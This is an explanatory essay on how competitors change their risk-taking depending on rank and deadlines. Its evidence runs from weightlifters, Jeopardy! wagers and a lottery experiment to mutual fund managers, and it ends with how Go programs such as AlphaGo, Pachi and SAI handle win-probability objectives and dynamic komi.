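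A competitor in a larger field may be ahead of one target and behind another. Suppose the second-placed of three competitors can keep that place by playing safe, or take a gamble that is equally likely to end in first or last place:

| Prizes for first, second and third | Average from playing safe | Average from gambling |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 10, 6, 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 10, 0, −12 | 0 | −1 |

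A good second prize makes this competitor play safe, and so does a large penalty for finishing last. The same penalty encourages the competitor in third place to gamble, because that competitor already faces it and gambling offers a chance to escape it.

Weightlifting provides a test with real prizes. Lifters get three attempts at each of two lifts, and their score is the sum of their best weight in each. They announce the weight before each attempt, so researchers can observe the risk separately from the result. A heavier weight is riskier because it adds more to the score if the lift succeeds but is more likely to fail. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. To separate the effect of rank from that of ability, they compared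 each athlete's attempts at different stages of the same competition.

Announced weights were lowest for the leader, rose until sixth place and then fell. Athletes announced at least 1.8 kg more when in sixth place than when in first, about half the average increase between attempts. Beyond 17th place, announcements were not significantly different from the leader's.

The prizes explain much of this pattern. When each rank was estimated separately, the largest differences between neighbouring ranks were from first to second (0.40 kg) and from third to fourth (0.24 kg). Only the top three win medals, so a lifter in fourth has more to gain from a risk than one in third, who has a medal to protect. Athletes also announced 1.2 kg more when the rival above was close and the one below was far away, and 1.2 kg less in the reverse case.

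The athletes near the bottom didn't follow the simple rule that a competitor who is behind should gamble. Genakos and Pagliero point out that athletes further down the ranking are less likely to catch the leaders and gain less from moving up a place. A lifter in 18th place may be no closer to a medal even after lifting a few extra kilograms.

Athletes were also less likely to lift a given weight when they were near the top of the rankings, which doesn't fit the standard models. The same athlete was about 10 percentage points more likely to succeed in sixth place than in first, and allowing for tiredness barely changed the result. Genakos and Pagliero suggest psychological pressure as the cause, because success rates were also lower at the Olympics and World Championships than at the less prestigious European Championships. A leader's cautious choice may therefore be less safe than it is in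 those models.

### Quiz champions who bet too much

*Jeopardy!* is an American quiz show in which three contestants finish by secretly betting any part of their winnings on one last clue. In an ordinary game, contestants mainly aim to come first. Under Boyd's Rule, a rule of thumb listed in J! Archive's *Help*, the leader bets enough to stay ahead even if the closest rival doubles their score. The rule is named after a contestant who bet nothing, answered correctly and finished one dollar behind a rival.

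A leader who has $12,000 against a rival's $9,000, for example, should bet $6,001. This bet protects the lead in the same way as covering another boat, although it looks like a gamble. Both players face the same clue, and a leader who answers correctly will win whatever the rival does.

The trailing player can take advantage of this. If the leader bets $6,001 and is wrong, they fall to $5,999, so a rival who bets nothing wins with $9,000. A rival who bets everything must also answer correctly to win. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, which describes how IBM's quiz-playing program chose its bets, notes that betting nothing may help a second-placed player with at least two thirds of the leader's score. The trailing player can play safe because the leader's bet already makes the margin volatile. But a leader who expects this could bet less than $3,000 and be sure of winning,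 so being unpredictable is again an advantage.

Contestants have a different objective in the show's Tournament of Champions, because the four highest-scoring non-winners from the first round advance to the semi-finals along with the winners. HuffPost (2011) reports on a study by Elizabeth Boyle and Zur Shapira of 55 games from 11 tournaments between 1990 and 2001. A contestant who finished with $8,000 had an 80% chance of advancing without winning, and one with $9,300 was almost certain to advance. Interviews confirmed that the contestants knew these figures.

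More than half the leaders still bet to secure first place, and 56% of those who did were eliminated. A leader with a low score might have been eliminated anyway, so this figure alone doesn't prove that the bets were mistakes. The evidence is clearer for leaders who already had at least $9,300, because 43% of them bet even though betting could only reduce their chances.

In one 2001 game, the leader had $7,800 and bet $6,201, just enough to beat a rival who had $7,000 and might double it. The rival bet only $1,000, aiming for $8,000. Both answered wrongly, so the leader dropped to $1,599 and lost to the rival's $6,000. If the leader had bet $200, also aiming for $8,000, the wrong answer would have left $7,600, enough to win.

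*The Perils of Betting to Win* (Boyle and Shapira, 2006), an earlier paper on the tournament, found that very few contestants made the best response to their rivals' positions. *The Liability of Leading*, the published study, argues that leaders focus on keeping first place and take excessive risks to do so, the opposite of what the theory predicts for an agent that is ahead. Habit is another possible explanation, because these contestants had become champions by winning ordinary games, where covering the second-placed player is good advice.

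### A contest where betting never helps

Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, tested whether competition makes people take risks even when there is no reason to. They divided 192 Norwegian students into groups of two or four for 15 rounds. In each round, every player received 100 units and could bet any number of them in a lottery with a 20% chance of winning. The player with the most units at the end of the round won a cash prize, and the others got nothing. A random draw settled ties.

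The best bet is always zero. In a group of four, a player who bets less than the other three wins whenever those three all lose the lottery, which happens 51% of the time. If everyone bets zero, each player has a 25% chance of the prize, while a player who bet instead would have to win the lottery, which has a 20% chance.

Most students bet anyway:

| Contest | Average bet | Bet zero in round 1 | Bet zero in round 15 |
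|---|---|---|---|
| Four players, winner's total shown, lottery pays 10 times the bet | 52.1 | 11% | 21% |
| Four players, winner's total shown, lottery pays 4 times the bet | 50.5 | 7% | 34% |
| Four players, winner's total hidden, lottery pays 4 times the bet | 36.7 | 20% | 28% |
| Two players, winner's total hidden, lottery pays 4 times the bet | 17.8 | 35% | 75% |

The students seem to have distinguished winning units from winning the prize. Their average bet was almost the same whether the lottery paid 4 times the stake, which loses units on average, or 10 times, which gains them.

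Learning the winner's total made people bet more. At the lower payout, players who saw a total of 250 units could tell that the winner had bet 50 and succeeded, but they couldn't see the bets that had failed. Players bet more after seeing a higher winning total, although they were more likely to bet zero after seeing someone win with 100 units. When the payout was lower and the winner's total was shown, players who never bet zero raised their average bet from 67 in the first five rounds to 81 in the last five.

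Eriksen and Kvaløy suggest that people follow a rule of thumb that winning requires taking risks. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, but the rule would be right in a larger field. If ten players all had 100 units and nobody bet, they would be tied, but each would have only a 10% chance of the prize. A player who bet even one unit would double that to 20%. *Competition and Risk-Taking* (2022) reports the same effect in a tournament model and in data from professional biathlon, a sport that combines skiing and shooting, where athletes take more risk when they have more competitors and when the standings are closer.

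## Fund managers who trail or lead at mid-year

A mutual fund pools money from many investors, and its management company usually charges them a fixed percentage of the fund's assets each year. The company therefore earns more if the fund attracts new money. The manager who chooses the investments tends to earn more too, because pay generally rises with fund size. Popular rankings compare funds by calendar year, so the final result is set at the end of December.

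Investors reward success more than they punish failure. In *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, Chevalier and Ellison (1995) estimated how investors moved money in response to the returns of US growth funds between 1982 and 1992, and found that the shape of this response gives managers a reason to raise or lower risk depending on their return so far that year. Sirri and Tufano (1998) found that investors put a lot of money into the best funds but are slow to leave poor ones, and that they react mostly to the previous year's return. In more recent data from *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024), new money increased the size of the top 5% of funds by nearly 12% over the following year.

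Suppose a fund with $1 billion charges 1% a year and will attract another $100 million only if it finishes the year in the top fifth. Finishing there would earn its management company an extra $1 million a year in fees, so the company holds something like an option that expires in December.

Like Browne's investor with a deadline, a fund manager who is below the cutoff at mid-year has a reason to take more risk, while one above it has a reason to take less. But managers also have to think about whether they will still have a job next year.

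### The first test

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, studied 334 growth-oriented US funds from 1976 to 1991. They divided each fund's volatility in the later part of the year by its volatility in the earlier part. A fund whose volatility rose from 4% a month to 5% would have a ratio of 1.25. They expected funds with below-median returns at mid-year (losers) to have a higher ratio than winners. This can hold even if every fund becomes less volatile, as long as the losers' volatility falls proportionally less.

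*Tournaments in the UK Mutual Fund Industry* (Jans and Otten, 2005) describes the test, which sorts funds into winners and losers, and separately into those with high and low ratios. If performance had no effect on risk, each of the four combinations would contain about 25% of the funds. Brown and colleagues found that losers tended to raise their volatility more than winners did, and that the effect strengthened as the industry grew and investors paid more attention to performance. Such a table shows how often losers raise risk more than winners, but not by how many percentage points. According to Jans and Otten, the effect was absent in the first half of the 1980s and appeared only from 1986 to 1991.

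### Measuring a fund's risk

Six monthly returns give only a rough estimate of volatility. If returns are independent and follow a bell curve, the typical error is about 32% of the true value, compared with about 6% for 125 daily returns. Busse (2001) therefore repeated the test with daily data in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, and the difference between losers and winners disappeared.

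Random error alone would hide a real difference more often than it would create a false one. Busse instead traced the monthly result to *autocorrelation*, the tendency of one day's return to resemble the previous day's. If rises tend to follow rises, daily movements add up over a month instead of cancelling out, so monthly returns vary more than daily volatility would suggest. A change in this tendency can look like a change in risk. However, Jans and Otten cite work by Goriaev, Nijman and Werker, who found that tests with monthly data are less sensitive to autocorrelation than tests with daily data.

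In *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Schwarz (2012) identified a different problem, which he called *sorting bias*. Ranking funds by their first-half returns also partly ranks them by first-half risk, and unusually high or low risk tends to return to normal.

Suppose 100 funds normally have a volatility of 15%. In the first half of one year, 50 of them happen to have a volatility of 18% and the other 50 a volatility of 12%. The market rises and the riskier funds gain most from it, so 35 of them finish in the top half, along with 15 of the safer ones. In the second half, every fund returns to 15%:

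| | Volatility falls from 18% to 15% | Volatility rises from 12% to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-year winners | 35 funds | 15 funds |
| Mid-year losers | 15 funds | 35 funds |

The test would show that 70% of losers but only 30% of winners raised their risk, even though no manager had looked at the rankings. If the market had fallen, the riskier funds would mostly have been losers, and the same return to normal risk levels would have made losers look cautious.

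Schwarz argues that this bias explains why earlier studies disagreed. After correcting for it, he still found that managers who were behind at mid-year increased their risk, whether the market had risen or fallen in the first half. His result supports Brown and colleagues' conclusion, but the bias casts doubt on their method. Karoui and Meier (2015) counter in *A note on sorting bias correction in regression-based mutual fund tournament tests* that the bias systematically affects only tests based on four-way tables, and that a regression can remove much of it by controlling for first-half volatility.

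### What managers actually traded

A fund that has done badly can become riskier without its manager doing anything. It probably owns many shares that have fallen in price, and such shares tend to become more volatile. Debt is one reason. A company with assets of 100 and debts of 50 has shares worth 50, so a 1% change in the value of its assets moves the shares by 2%. If the assets fall to 80, the shares are worth 30, and a 1% change in the assets moves the shares by 2.7%.

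Karoui and Meier's *Fund performance and subsequent risk* (2015) examined the holdings of 5,565 actively managed US funds from 1991 to 2010 to separate this effect from managers' decisions. On average, moving up a tenth of the mid-year rankings was associated with a drop of only 0.06 percentage points in monthly volatility, which averaged about 5%. Winners raised their volatility relative to losers in the 1990s but lowered it in the following decade.

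Index funds copy a market index, so their managers have little room to gamble. Yet in the same test, lower-ranked index funds also became more volatile, and the relationship was stronger than among active funds. Individual shares did too. Because the pattern appears even where nobody chooses the risk, it is weak evidence that active managers gamble when they are behind.

Karoui and Meier also calculated how volatile each active fund would have been if its manager had kept the previous December's portfolio all year. These estimates alone accounted for 66% of the variation in how much funds' volatility changed. The effect of second-half trades was not significantly related to mid-year rank.

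Trades in the first half lowered second-half volatility by 0.05 points for each tenth of the rankings that a fund was higher up. Karoui and Meier suggest that some managers may have started adjusting their risk before mid-year. But the managers made these trades while the first-half rankings were still forming, so not all of the trades can have been responses to those rankings.

### Why a leader might take more risk

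Basak and Makarov (2010) argue in *Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints* that researchers have been looking for the wrong pattern. In their model, many risk-neutral managers compete to beat the average fund. Each can hold a risky stock, a safe bond or a mixture, but can't borrow money or sell the stock short (sell borrowed shares to profit from a fall in price). The stock and the bond have the same expected return.

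Each additional point of lead over the average brings a fund more new money than the point before. Every manager, including one who is ahead, therefore wants the fund's return to vary widely relative to the average. Under a threshold objective, by contrast, a leader gains nothing by finishing further in front.

Suppose the average fund is worth 100 at mid-year and has half its money in the stock. One fund has grown to 120 and another has shrunk to 80. If the stock then rises by 10%, the average fund gains 5, and the two managers' choices have these effects:

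| Fund and holding | Change in the fund's value | Change relative to the average fund |
|---|---|---|
| Winner, all in the stock | +12 | +7 |
| Winner, all in the bond | 0 | −5 |
| Loser, all in the stock | +8 | +3 |
| Loser, all in the bond | 0 | −5 |

If the stock falls by 10%, all the signs reverse. The winner's margin moves most with the stock and the loser's moves most with the bond, so the winner buys the stock and the loser buys the bond. In general, if r is the fund's value, r̄ the average fund's value and ᾱ the share of the industry's money in the stock, a manager should choose the stock when

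r ≥ 2ᾱr̄.

The stock exposes the margin to an amount r − ᾱr̄, while the bond exposes it to ᾱr̄ in the opposite direction. The stock exposure is larger only when r is above 2ᾱr̄, which is 100 here. One fund's r is above 100 and the other's is below.

The losing manager in this model gambles by holding bonds while rivals hold shares. The fund's own value no longer moves, but the fund gains on its rivals if the market falls and loses ground to them if it rises. This manager would look cautious in a test based on the fund's total volatility. Basak and Makarov therefore think that evidence of winners taking more risk, such as Busse's, is compatible with a tournament.

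The short-sale limit simplifies the problem by preventing managers from taking ever larger positions. Without it, winners still choose the more volatile portfolios if they want new money more than they dislike risk. If their dislike of risk is stronger, volatility may not depend on performance, or may even fall as performance improves. The prediction also depends on the assumption that each further point of lead brings in more money than the one before.

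### Fear of dismissal

A manager far down the rankings may lose little new money by falling further, which encourages gambling, but may lose the job, which encourages caution. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2008), in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives and Managerial Risk Taking*, argue that which incentive is stronger depends on the stock market. When the market falls, funds attract little new money, bonuses shrink, companies close weak funds and dismissed managers struggle to find work. When it rises, success pays well and jobs are easier to find. Managers who trail at mid-year should therefore play safe in falling markets and gamble in rising ones.

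The researchers tested this on 18,924 yearly observations of US funds from 1980 to 2003. To measure the risk managers intended to take, they combined each fund's second-half holdings with the volatility of those shares in the first half. An unexpected rise in a share's volatility in the second half would therefore not count as a manager's decision to take more risk.

The market was down at mid-year in seven of the 24 years. In those years, the best-ranked managers raised their intended volatility by 1.6 percentage points more than the worst-ranked did (average volatility was 15.2%). In the other years, the worst-ranked managers raised it more. These two patterns cancelled out in the sample as a whole, so rank appeared to have no effect. When Kempf and colleagues analysed each year separately, they found a significant result in the predicted direction in 17 of the 24 years and in the opposite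 direction in only one.

This could explain why Brown and colleagues' effect appeared only after 1985. Markets rose and fell about equally often in the first half of the 1980s, then mostly rose. Jans and Otten found a similar reversal among 422 UK funds. Losers raised their risk more than winners did from 1989 to 1996, but less from 1997 to 2003. They suggest that managers had learned from Brown and colleagues' article, published in 1996, and that winners began taking more risk because they expected losers to do so. The falling markets of 2000 to 2002 are a simpler explanation for at least part of the change.

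Kempf and colleagues' result conflicts with Schwarz's finding that losers increase risk whatever the market has done. Sorting bias could explain the conflict, because in the example of 100 funds it makes losers look bold after the market rises and cautious after it falls. Measuring risk from holdings removes the effect of changes in the volatility of individual shares, but a portfolio that was unusually risky in the first half may still drift back towards the manager's normal level of risk. The evidence therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that fear of dismissal makes managers cautious.

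### Managers' own bonuses

Most of these studies infer a manager's incentives from how investors move their money. In *Mutual Fund Risk-Shifting and Management Contracts*, Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan looked instead at how companies pay the managers. They cite evidence that more than 79% of US managers receive a bonus that depends on beating a stated benchmark, such as a stock index, with no penalty for falling short. Among funds that disclose the amount, the bonus can reach three times the base salary.

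This payoff resembles an option, and extra volatility is worth most to a manager who is level with the benchmark. Suppose a bonus is proportional to the points by which the fund beats its benchmark, and the margin has a volatility of 4 points over the rest of the year. If the fund is level at mid-year, doubling the volatility raises the average number of points that earn a bonus from 1.6 to 3.2. If the fund is 10 points behind, doubling the volatility adds only 0.4 points, because the manager will probably get no bonus either way. It also adds only 0.4 points if the fund is 10 points ahead, because the manager will probably get a bonus anyway, and gains and losses change its size almost equally.

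Lee and colleagues tested this on 3,265 US funds between 2000 and 2013. As predicted, managers close to their benchmark at mid-year increased their risk the most. The effect was strongest in funds with a clearly stated benchmark, and managers without performance-based pay showed no sign of it. It also disappeared when the researchers assigned each fund a benchmark at random. A general tendency for volatility to return to normal should have affected all these funds alike, so the differences between them are good evidence that managers' pay contracts matter.

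Once the researchers accounted for the distance from the benchmark, the incentive to attract new money no longer had a significant effect. They also cite Spiegel and Zhang, who found in 2013 that flows rise in proportion to performance when estimated properly. If so, the original reason to expect a tournament for new money would largely disappear. Chen and colleagues' data still show the steepest increase in flows among the top fifth of funds, so the question remains open.

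Managers with extremely poor results also took more risk, an exception to the pattern. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the need to keep a job, the same motive Kempf and colleagues use to explain caution. The two accounts are compatible if managers are dismissed when their results fall below some threshold. A manager who will keep the job unless results get worse has a reason to be cautious, while one who expects to be dismissed anyway has a reason to gamble.

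Hedge funds often pay their managers a share of profits above the fund's previous peak value, which creates a similar incentive around that peak.

### A leader with several rivals

According to the original argument, losers will raise their risk, but the gap in risk between losers and winners could also come from winners lowering theirs. Chen and colleagues focus on this distinction. In their model, funds of equal ability compete for a single prize and can choose any level of risk up to a maximum. The trailing funds always choose the maximum. If the leader has at least two rivals, it reduces risk only when its lead is large enough.

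Suppose the rivals are level with each other and each has a volatility of 1 over the time left. The leader can eliminate all risk or match the rivals' volatility, with these chances of winning:

| Lead | Rivals | Leader takes no risk | Leader takes full risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | One | 57.9% | 55.6% |
| 0.2 | Two | 33.6% | 39.1% |
| 1 | One | 84.1% | 76.0% |
| 1 | Two | 70.8% | 63.4% |

With one rival, even a tiny lead is worth protecting. If there are two rivals, there is a good chance that at least one will overtake a leader who is only 0.2 ahead, so the leader must keep taking risks too. The more rivals there are, the larger the lead must be before it makes sense to play safe.

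Chen and colleagues tested the model on daily returns from 1999 to 2022, with 58,419 yearly observations of US funds in 12 investment styles. They compared volatility in the second half of the year with that in the first. Funds in the top fifth of their category at the end of June reduced their volatility by 0.42 percentage points more than funds in the middle, a small difference given that average volatility was 20%.

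The reduction in volatility was much larger for funds with big leads. Each extra point above the top-fifth cutoff was associated with a further reduction of about 0.63 points. The typical fund in the leading group was only 1.5 points above the cutoff, so most leaders had only a small lead to protect. Funds in the top 5% reduced their volatility by about 1.9 points, while those between the 80th and 90th percentiles barely changed theirs.

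Contrary to the model, funds in the bottom fifth also reduced their volatility, by 0.34 points more than those in the middle. Chen and colleagues suggest that the managers of these funds feared dismissal. Another possible reason is that funds at both ends of the rankings probably had an unusually volatile first half and then returned to normal, which could also explain part of the leaders' reduction. However, volatility fell more steeply with the size of a fund's lead than with the size of its deficit, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that leaders were acting deliberately.

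### What investors lose

Investors could benefit if managers changed their funds' risk to take advantage of new opportunities. Huang, Sialm and Zhang tested this in *Risk Shifting and Mutual Fund Performance* (2009), using data on 2,335 US funds from 1980 to 2006. They compared each fund's actual volatility over the previous 36 months with the volatility its latest holdings would have had over the same months. Because both figures cover the same period, a change in the market can't produce a difference between them.

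The funds that increased risk the most raised their volatility by an average of 4.75 percentage points, or about 26%. They then earned 2.6% a year less than other investments with similar exposure to the market and to common types of share. Funds with stable risk earned only 0.7% a year less than their own comparable investments. On an investment of $10,000, the difference between the two groups is about $190 a year.

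The losses came mainly from funds that took on *idiosyncratic risk*, risk specific to particular companies or industries, for example by concentrating on fewer shares. Funds that raised risk by holding less cash or buying shares more sensitive to the market did only slightly worse than before. Trading costs don't seem to be the main cause, because the poor results came mostly from funds that traded relatively little.

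Fund companies that charge higher fees gain more from each dollar of new money, and their funds were more likely to increase risk. Among funds with above-median expenses, 14.7% raised their volatility by more than 2.5 points, and these later earned 2.9% a year less than comparable investments. Among cheaper funds, 10.5% did so, and these earned 1.2% a year less. In a revised version of the study, Huang and colleagues also report that the harm was greater for funds that had already been doing badly.

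These figures fit the idea that managers sometimes serve their own interests at investors' expense, but less skilled managers may also be more inclined to change their risk. The study counts increases in risk at any time of year and for any reason, so the difference of 1.9 percentage points does not measure the cost of the December deadline. Lee and colleagues used the same method to estimate that risk shifting caused by bonus contracts costs about $26 billion a year. Their estimate is more closely tied to incentives, but it relies on the same comparison of returns.

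### How large the effect is, and how much comes from the deadline

The studies use different measures, but most of their estimates are modest when set against a fund's total volatility:

| Study | Comparison | Difference as a share of average volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Karoui and Meier | Worst-ranked and best-ranked funds, 1991–2010 | About 12%, with losers raising risk more |
| Kempf and colleagues | Worst-ranked and best-ranked funds when the market was down | About 11%, with winners raising risk more |
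| Chen and colleagues | Top fifth and middle of the rankings | About 2%, with leaders cutting risk more |
| Chen and colleagues | Top 5% and middle of the rankings | About 10%, with leaders cutting risk more |

Changes in total volatility may understate how much managers adjust their risk, because most volatility comes from market movements that also affect their rivals. After removing the effects of the market and other common factors, Chen and colleagues found that funds in the top 5% cut their remaining volatility by 2.2 to 2.5 percentage points. That is a large cut, since this remaining volatility is between 1.7% and 9.9% for nine funds in ten.

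The strongest evidence for a deadline effect comes from changes in behaviour as December approaches. Chen and colleagues repeated their comparison with later starting points, ranking funds again each month. The leading fifth's extra reduction in volatility grew from 0.42 points from July onwards to 0.82 points in December alone. The theory predicts this increase, because a given lead becomes safer as time runs out. The bottom fifth's reduction became too small to distinguish from zero late in the year, but these funds showed no clear sign of the late gamble that the theory also predicts. Chevalier and Ellison had earlier compared funds' holdings in September and December and found that managers changed their risk in line with their incentives.

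The evidence on trailing managers depends much more on the method. Schwarz found that they gambled, Karoui and Meier found little sign of gambling in the managers' trades, and Chen and colleagues found that they became more cautious. A manager's bonus and the risk of dismissal seem to matter at least as much as the chance of attracting new money.

Researchers can't easily isolate the effect of the deadline because so many managers share it. Lee and colleagues report that well over 90% of the bonus contracts they read base a significant part of the bonus on annual results, and investors compare funds by calendar year. Researchers therefore have few managers with a different horizon to compare them with, and other things that happen in finance every December could contribute to the same pattern.

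## Game-playing programs built to win rather than to score

Researchers know a game-playing program's objective because its designers chose it, whereas they can only infer what a fund manager is trying to achieve. The program also has no career to protect and no desire to win back losses.

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. White normally gets 7.5 extra points, called *komi*, for moving second. A win by half a point counts the same as a win by 50, so a program that maximises its probability of winning has a threshold objective.

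### How AlphaGo chose its moves

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a professional with 18 world titles, by four games to one. Müller's lecture *Mastering the Game of Go*, given during the match, describes AlphaGo's main parts. One neural network suggests promising moves, and another, the value network, estimates the probability of winning from any position. Monte Carlo tree search uses both networks to explore possible continuations. It averages the estimates for the positions that follow each candidate move and spends most of its time on the moves with the highest averages.

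The score affects AlphaGo's choice of move only through the probability of winning. Irpan, an AI researcher who wrote about each game during the match, discusses a choice between a move that wins by one point 90% of the time and a move that wins by ten points 80% of the time. AlphaGo picks the first because it is more likely to win.

This explains some of the moves that puzzled commentators. Late in game 2, AlphaGo gave up points it could have kept. Irpan suggests that these moves forced a series of replies that settled part of the board, which left Lee fewer ways to come back. In game 3, according to Müller, AlphaGo "relaxes" after taking the lead but keeps the lead safe.

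### Game 4

AlphaGo had won the first three games and held a strong position for the first half of the fourth. According to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, commentators singled out Lee's brilliant move 78 and AlphaGo's mistaken reply. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AlphaGo team, said that the value network's estimate was around 70% at move 79 and "dived" at move 87 (NPR, 2016). AlphaGo then played several very poor moves, which Yoon (2016), in *Go champion strikes back to score first victory against AI*, called "strange". It resigned after move 180.

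AlphaGo still estimated that it was well ahead when it made its mistake at move 79, so the mistake was not a gamble by a losing player. According to Müller, AlphaGo needed to compromise in a complicated fight but played as if it could win everything. Only the moves it made after its estimate fell could be gambles from behind.

9to5Google quotes Mile Gu, a professor at Nanyang Technological University, who argued that when every reasonable move has a low chance of winning, the program plays moves that reverse the game unless the opponent finds the one correct reply.

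Suppose a program that is behind has a 2% chance of winning if it plays a solid move. It could instead set a trap that wins if the opponent misses the right reply, but otherwise loses points and leaves a 1% chance of winning. If the opponent misses the reply 5% of the time, the trap wins with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%, and the program should set it. If the opponent misses it only once in a thousand games, the trap wins about 1.1% of the time and the solid move is better. The trap is the better choice only if the opponent errs more than about 1% of the time.

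AlphaGo had no model of Lee. Irpan pointed out that it judged moves by how well it would do against itself, so it could overestimate the chance that a top professional would miss an obvious reply. Each time such a trap fails, the program falls further behind, which makes the next trap look more attractive. Irpan reported that weaker Go programs had collapsed this way before, and that he had seen a tic-tac-toe test program gamble on the same principle. He trusted this explanation for game 4 more than any other, but stressed that it was a theory.

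AlphaGo did not always play badly when it was behind. Müller notes that Lee led for part of game 1 and that AlphaGo kept up the pressure until Lee made mistakes. AlphaGo also fell behind early in game 5 but won.

### When every move looks the same

A program in a hopeless position may also play badly because it can't tell which moves are better. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *SAI*, describe the probability of winning with an S-shaped curve, or *sigmoid*:

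ρ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(d + x))).

Here d is the player's expected final margin, including komi, and x is any number of imaginary bonus points. The number β sets how steep the curve is. It is low when much could still change and rises to about 10 when the score is nearly settled.

In the following table, β is 0.5 and the program compares a good move with one that is a single point worse. The last column applies if the program estimates each probability by playing random games to the end. It gives the number of games per move at which the true difference between the probabilities is twice the standard error, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance.

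| Expected margin after each move | Chance of winning after each move | Difference | Random games needed per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, or 1 behind | 50.0%, 37.8% | 12.2 points | 130 |
| 10 ahead, or 9 ahead | 99.33%, 98.90% | 0.43 points | 3,800 |
| 20 ahead, or 19 ahead | 99.995%, 99.993% | 0.003 points | 550,000 |
| 9 behind, or 10 behind | 1.10%, 0.67% | 0.43 points | 3,800 |

The worse move always loses one point on the board, but its effect on the probability of winning almost vanishes when either side is far ahead. A value network doesn't have to play random games, but its estimates contain errors too. An error of half a percentage point hardly matters in a level game, but it is enough to make a program that is 10 points ahead rank the worse move above the better one.

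Choosing the highest of many noisy estimates makes this worse. Suppose a losing program has 200 possible moves, each with a true 1% chance of winning, and tests each with 1,000 random games. The luckiest move will typically win about 2% of its games, so the program will choose it although it is no better than the others. *MCTS with Information Sharing* (Baudiš, 2011) describes how real programs that are losing tend to pick the move their simulations misjudge the most, which the opponent can easily refute, when ideally they would set a sophisticated trap.

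Later programs rely more on their networks' suggestions, so their choices in such positions are less random. KataGo, a program that David Wu released in 2019, explores the move with the highest value of

V + 1.1 × P × √N / (1 + n),

where V is the average result the search has found for the move so far, P is the probability the network gave the move before any search, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total for all moves. If V is the same for every move, the search divides its time roughly in proportion to P. It then adds almost nothing to the network's first impression.

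A gamble and a move chosen because of random error can look alike on the board, but a longer search can help tell them apart. If a trap really is the best chance, the program should still choose it after searching longer, but it should usually replace a move that it chose because of random error. The published figures for game 4 don't show which of these explains the program's play, since Hassabis didn't say how far the estimate fell, and both may have contributed.

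The same distinction applies to a program that is ahead. It may give up three points to end a dangerous fight, which is sound play, or because two moves both appear to win 99.9% of the time and it is indifferent between them. That indifference is harmless only if the estimates are right.

### Dynamic komi

Handicap games often create lopsided positions. The weaker player starts with up to nine extra stones, so a program that receives them may win nearly all its simulations from the first move. Baudiš notes that a strong human would secure the lead and avoid complications, while a Monte Carlo program plays aimlessly and can gradually put its lead at risk. Strong humans who are far behind usually wait patiently for their opponent to make mistakes.

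*Dynamic komi* gives the program an imaginary handicap when it is ahead and an imaginary bonus when it is behind, without changing the real score. In the table above, a 10-point handicap would take the program from the second row back to the first, where a one-point mistake lowers its chance of winning by 12.2 percentage points.

Baudiš tested two main versions of the adjustment in a program called Pachi. The simpler one, for handicap games, starts at about 7 points per handicap stone and falls steadily to zero by move 200. With six stones, the adjustment is 42 points at the start and 21 at move 100.

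The other version adjusts the imaginary handicap according to Pachi's estimated chance of winning. It adds a point when the estimate rises above 50% and takes one off when it drops below 45%. Once a handicap has pushed the estimate below 45%, Pachi never uses that handicap again, which stops it from switching back and forth near the end. It also limits any imaginary bonus to 30 points and removes it when the board is nearly full, so that it can detect a lost game and resign.

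With this second version of dynamic komi, Pachi won 54% of even games against a copy without dynamic komi at 3.6 minutes per game, and 58% to 59% at 20 or 30 minutes. Against another program, GNU Go, its win rate rose only from 27% to 29%, which is within the margin of error. The benefit was clearer in handicap games. Both versions helped when Pachi received extra stones, but only the second helped when Pachi gave extra stones to its opponent.

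Dynamic komi, which makes a Go program search as if it needed a different score to win, can therefore help it win more often, because the program's estimates distinguish moves better when they are near 50%. If the estimates were perfect, dynamic komi could only hurt, because the program would sometimes reject the move most likely to win.

### Learning the whole curve

Maximising the expected score instead of the probability of winning would also make every point matter, but it would change the objective too much. Suppose one move wins by half a point for certain, and another has a 10% chance of winning by 60 points and a 90% chance of losing by 2. The second move has the higher average margin, 4.2 points, but loses nine games out of ten. Morandin and colleagues give this kind of choice as a reason why score-maximising programs are weaker.

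SAI (Sensible Artificial Intelligence) instead learns both the expected margin and the steepness β for each position, so it can calculate its chance of winning under any komi. Each game shows only who won under one komi, so SAI also starts new training games from uneven positions, with the komi changed to make them fair.

*SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019) then lets the program average its chance of winning over a range of imaginary handicaps. Two settings between 0 and 1, λ and μ, fix the ends of the range. A setting of 0 gives the real komi, and a setting of 1 gives the komi that would make the current position even. With λ = 1 and μ = 0, a program that is 10 points ahead averages over handicaps from 0 to 10. In the example with β = 0.5, the good move then scores 86.3% and the move that loses a point scores 80.7%. The difference is 5.5 percentage points, about 13 times as large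 as with the real komi alone.

SAI fixes this range at the start of each search. If it recalculated the range for every future position, a blunder that turned a lead into a deficit would receive an imaginary bonus, making it look less harmful than it was.

The researchers tested three strong networks on a 9 by 9 board, with 400 games for each setting. These are averages for two of the match-ups:

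| Setting | Wins as Black against an equal opponent | Wins as White against a weak opponent | Average winning margin against the weak opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real komi only | 30.0% | 97.2% | 7.5 points |
| λ = 1, μ = 0 throughout | 11.5% | 96.5% | 16.6 |
| λ = 1, μ = 0 only when the estimate is above 50% | 29.3% | 95.5% | 23.5 |
| λ = 1, μ = 1 throughout | 0.5% | 80.8% | 31.2 |

Black wins only 30% of games even with the real komi, because a komi of 7.5 favours White on the small board. Black is usually behind, and a program that treats a losing position as level plays for points when it needs to change who wins. Using the adjustment only when ahead avoids nearly all of the extra losses this causes. Against the weak opponent, it tripled the winning margin and led to fewer than two extra losses per hundred games.

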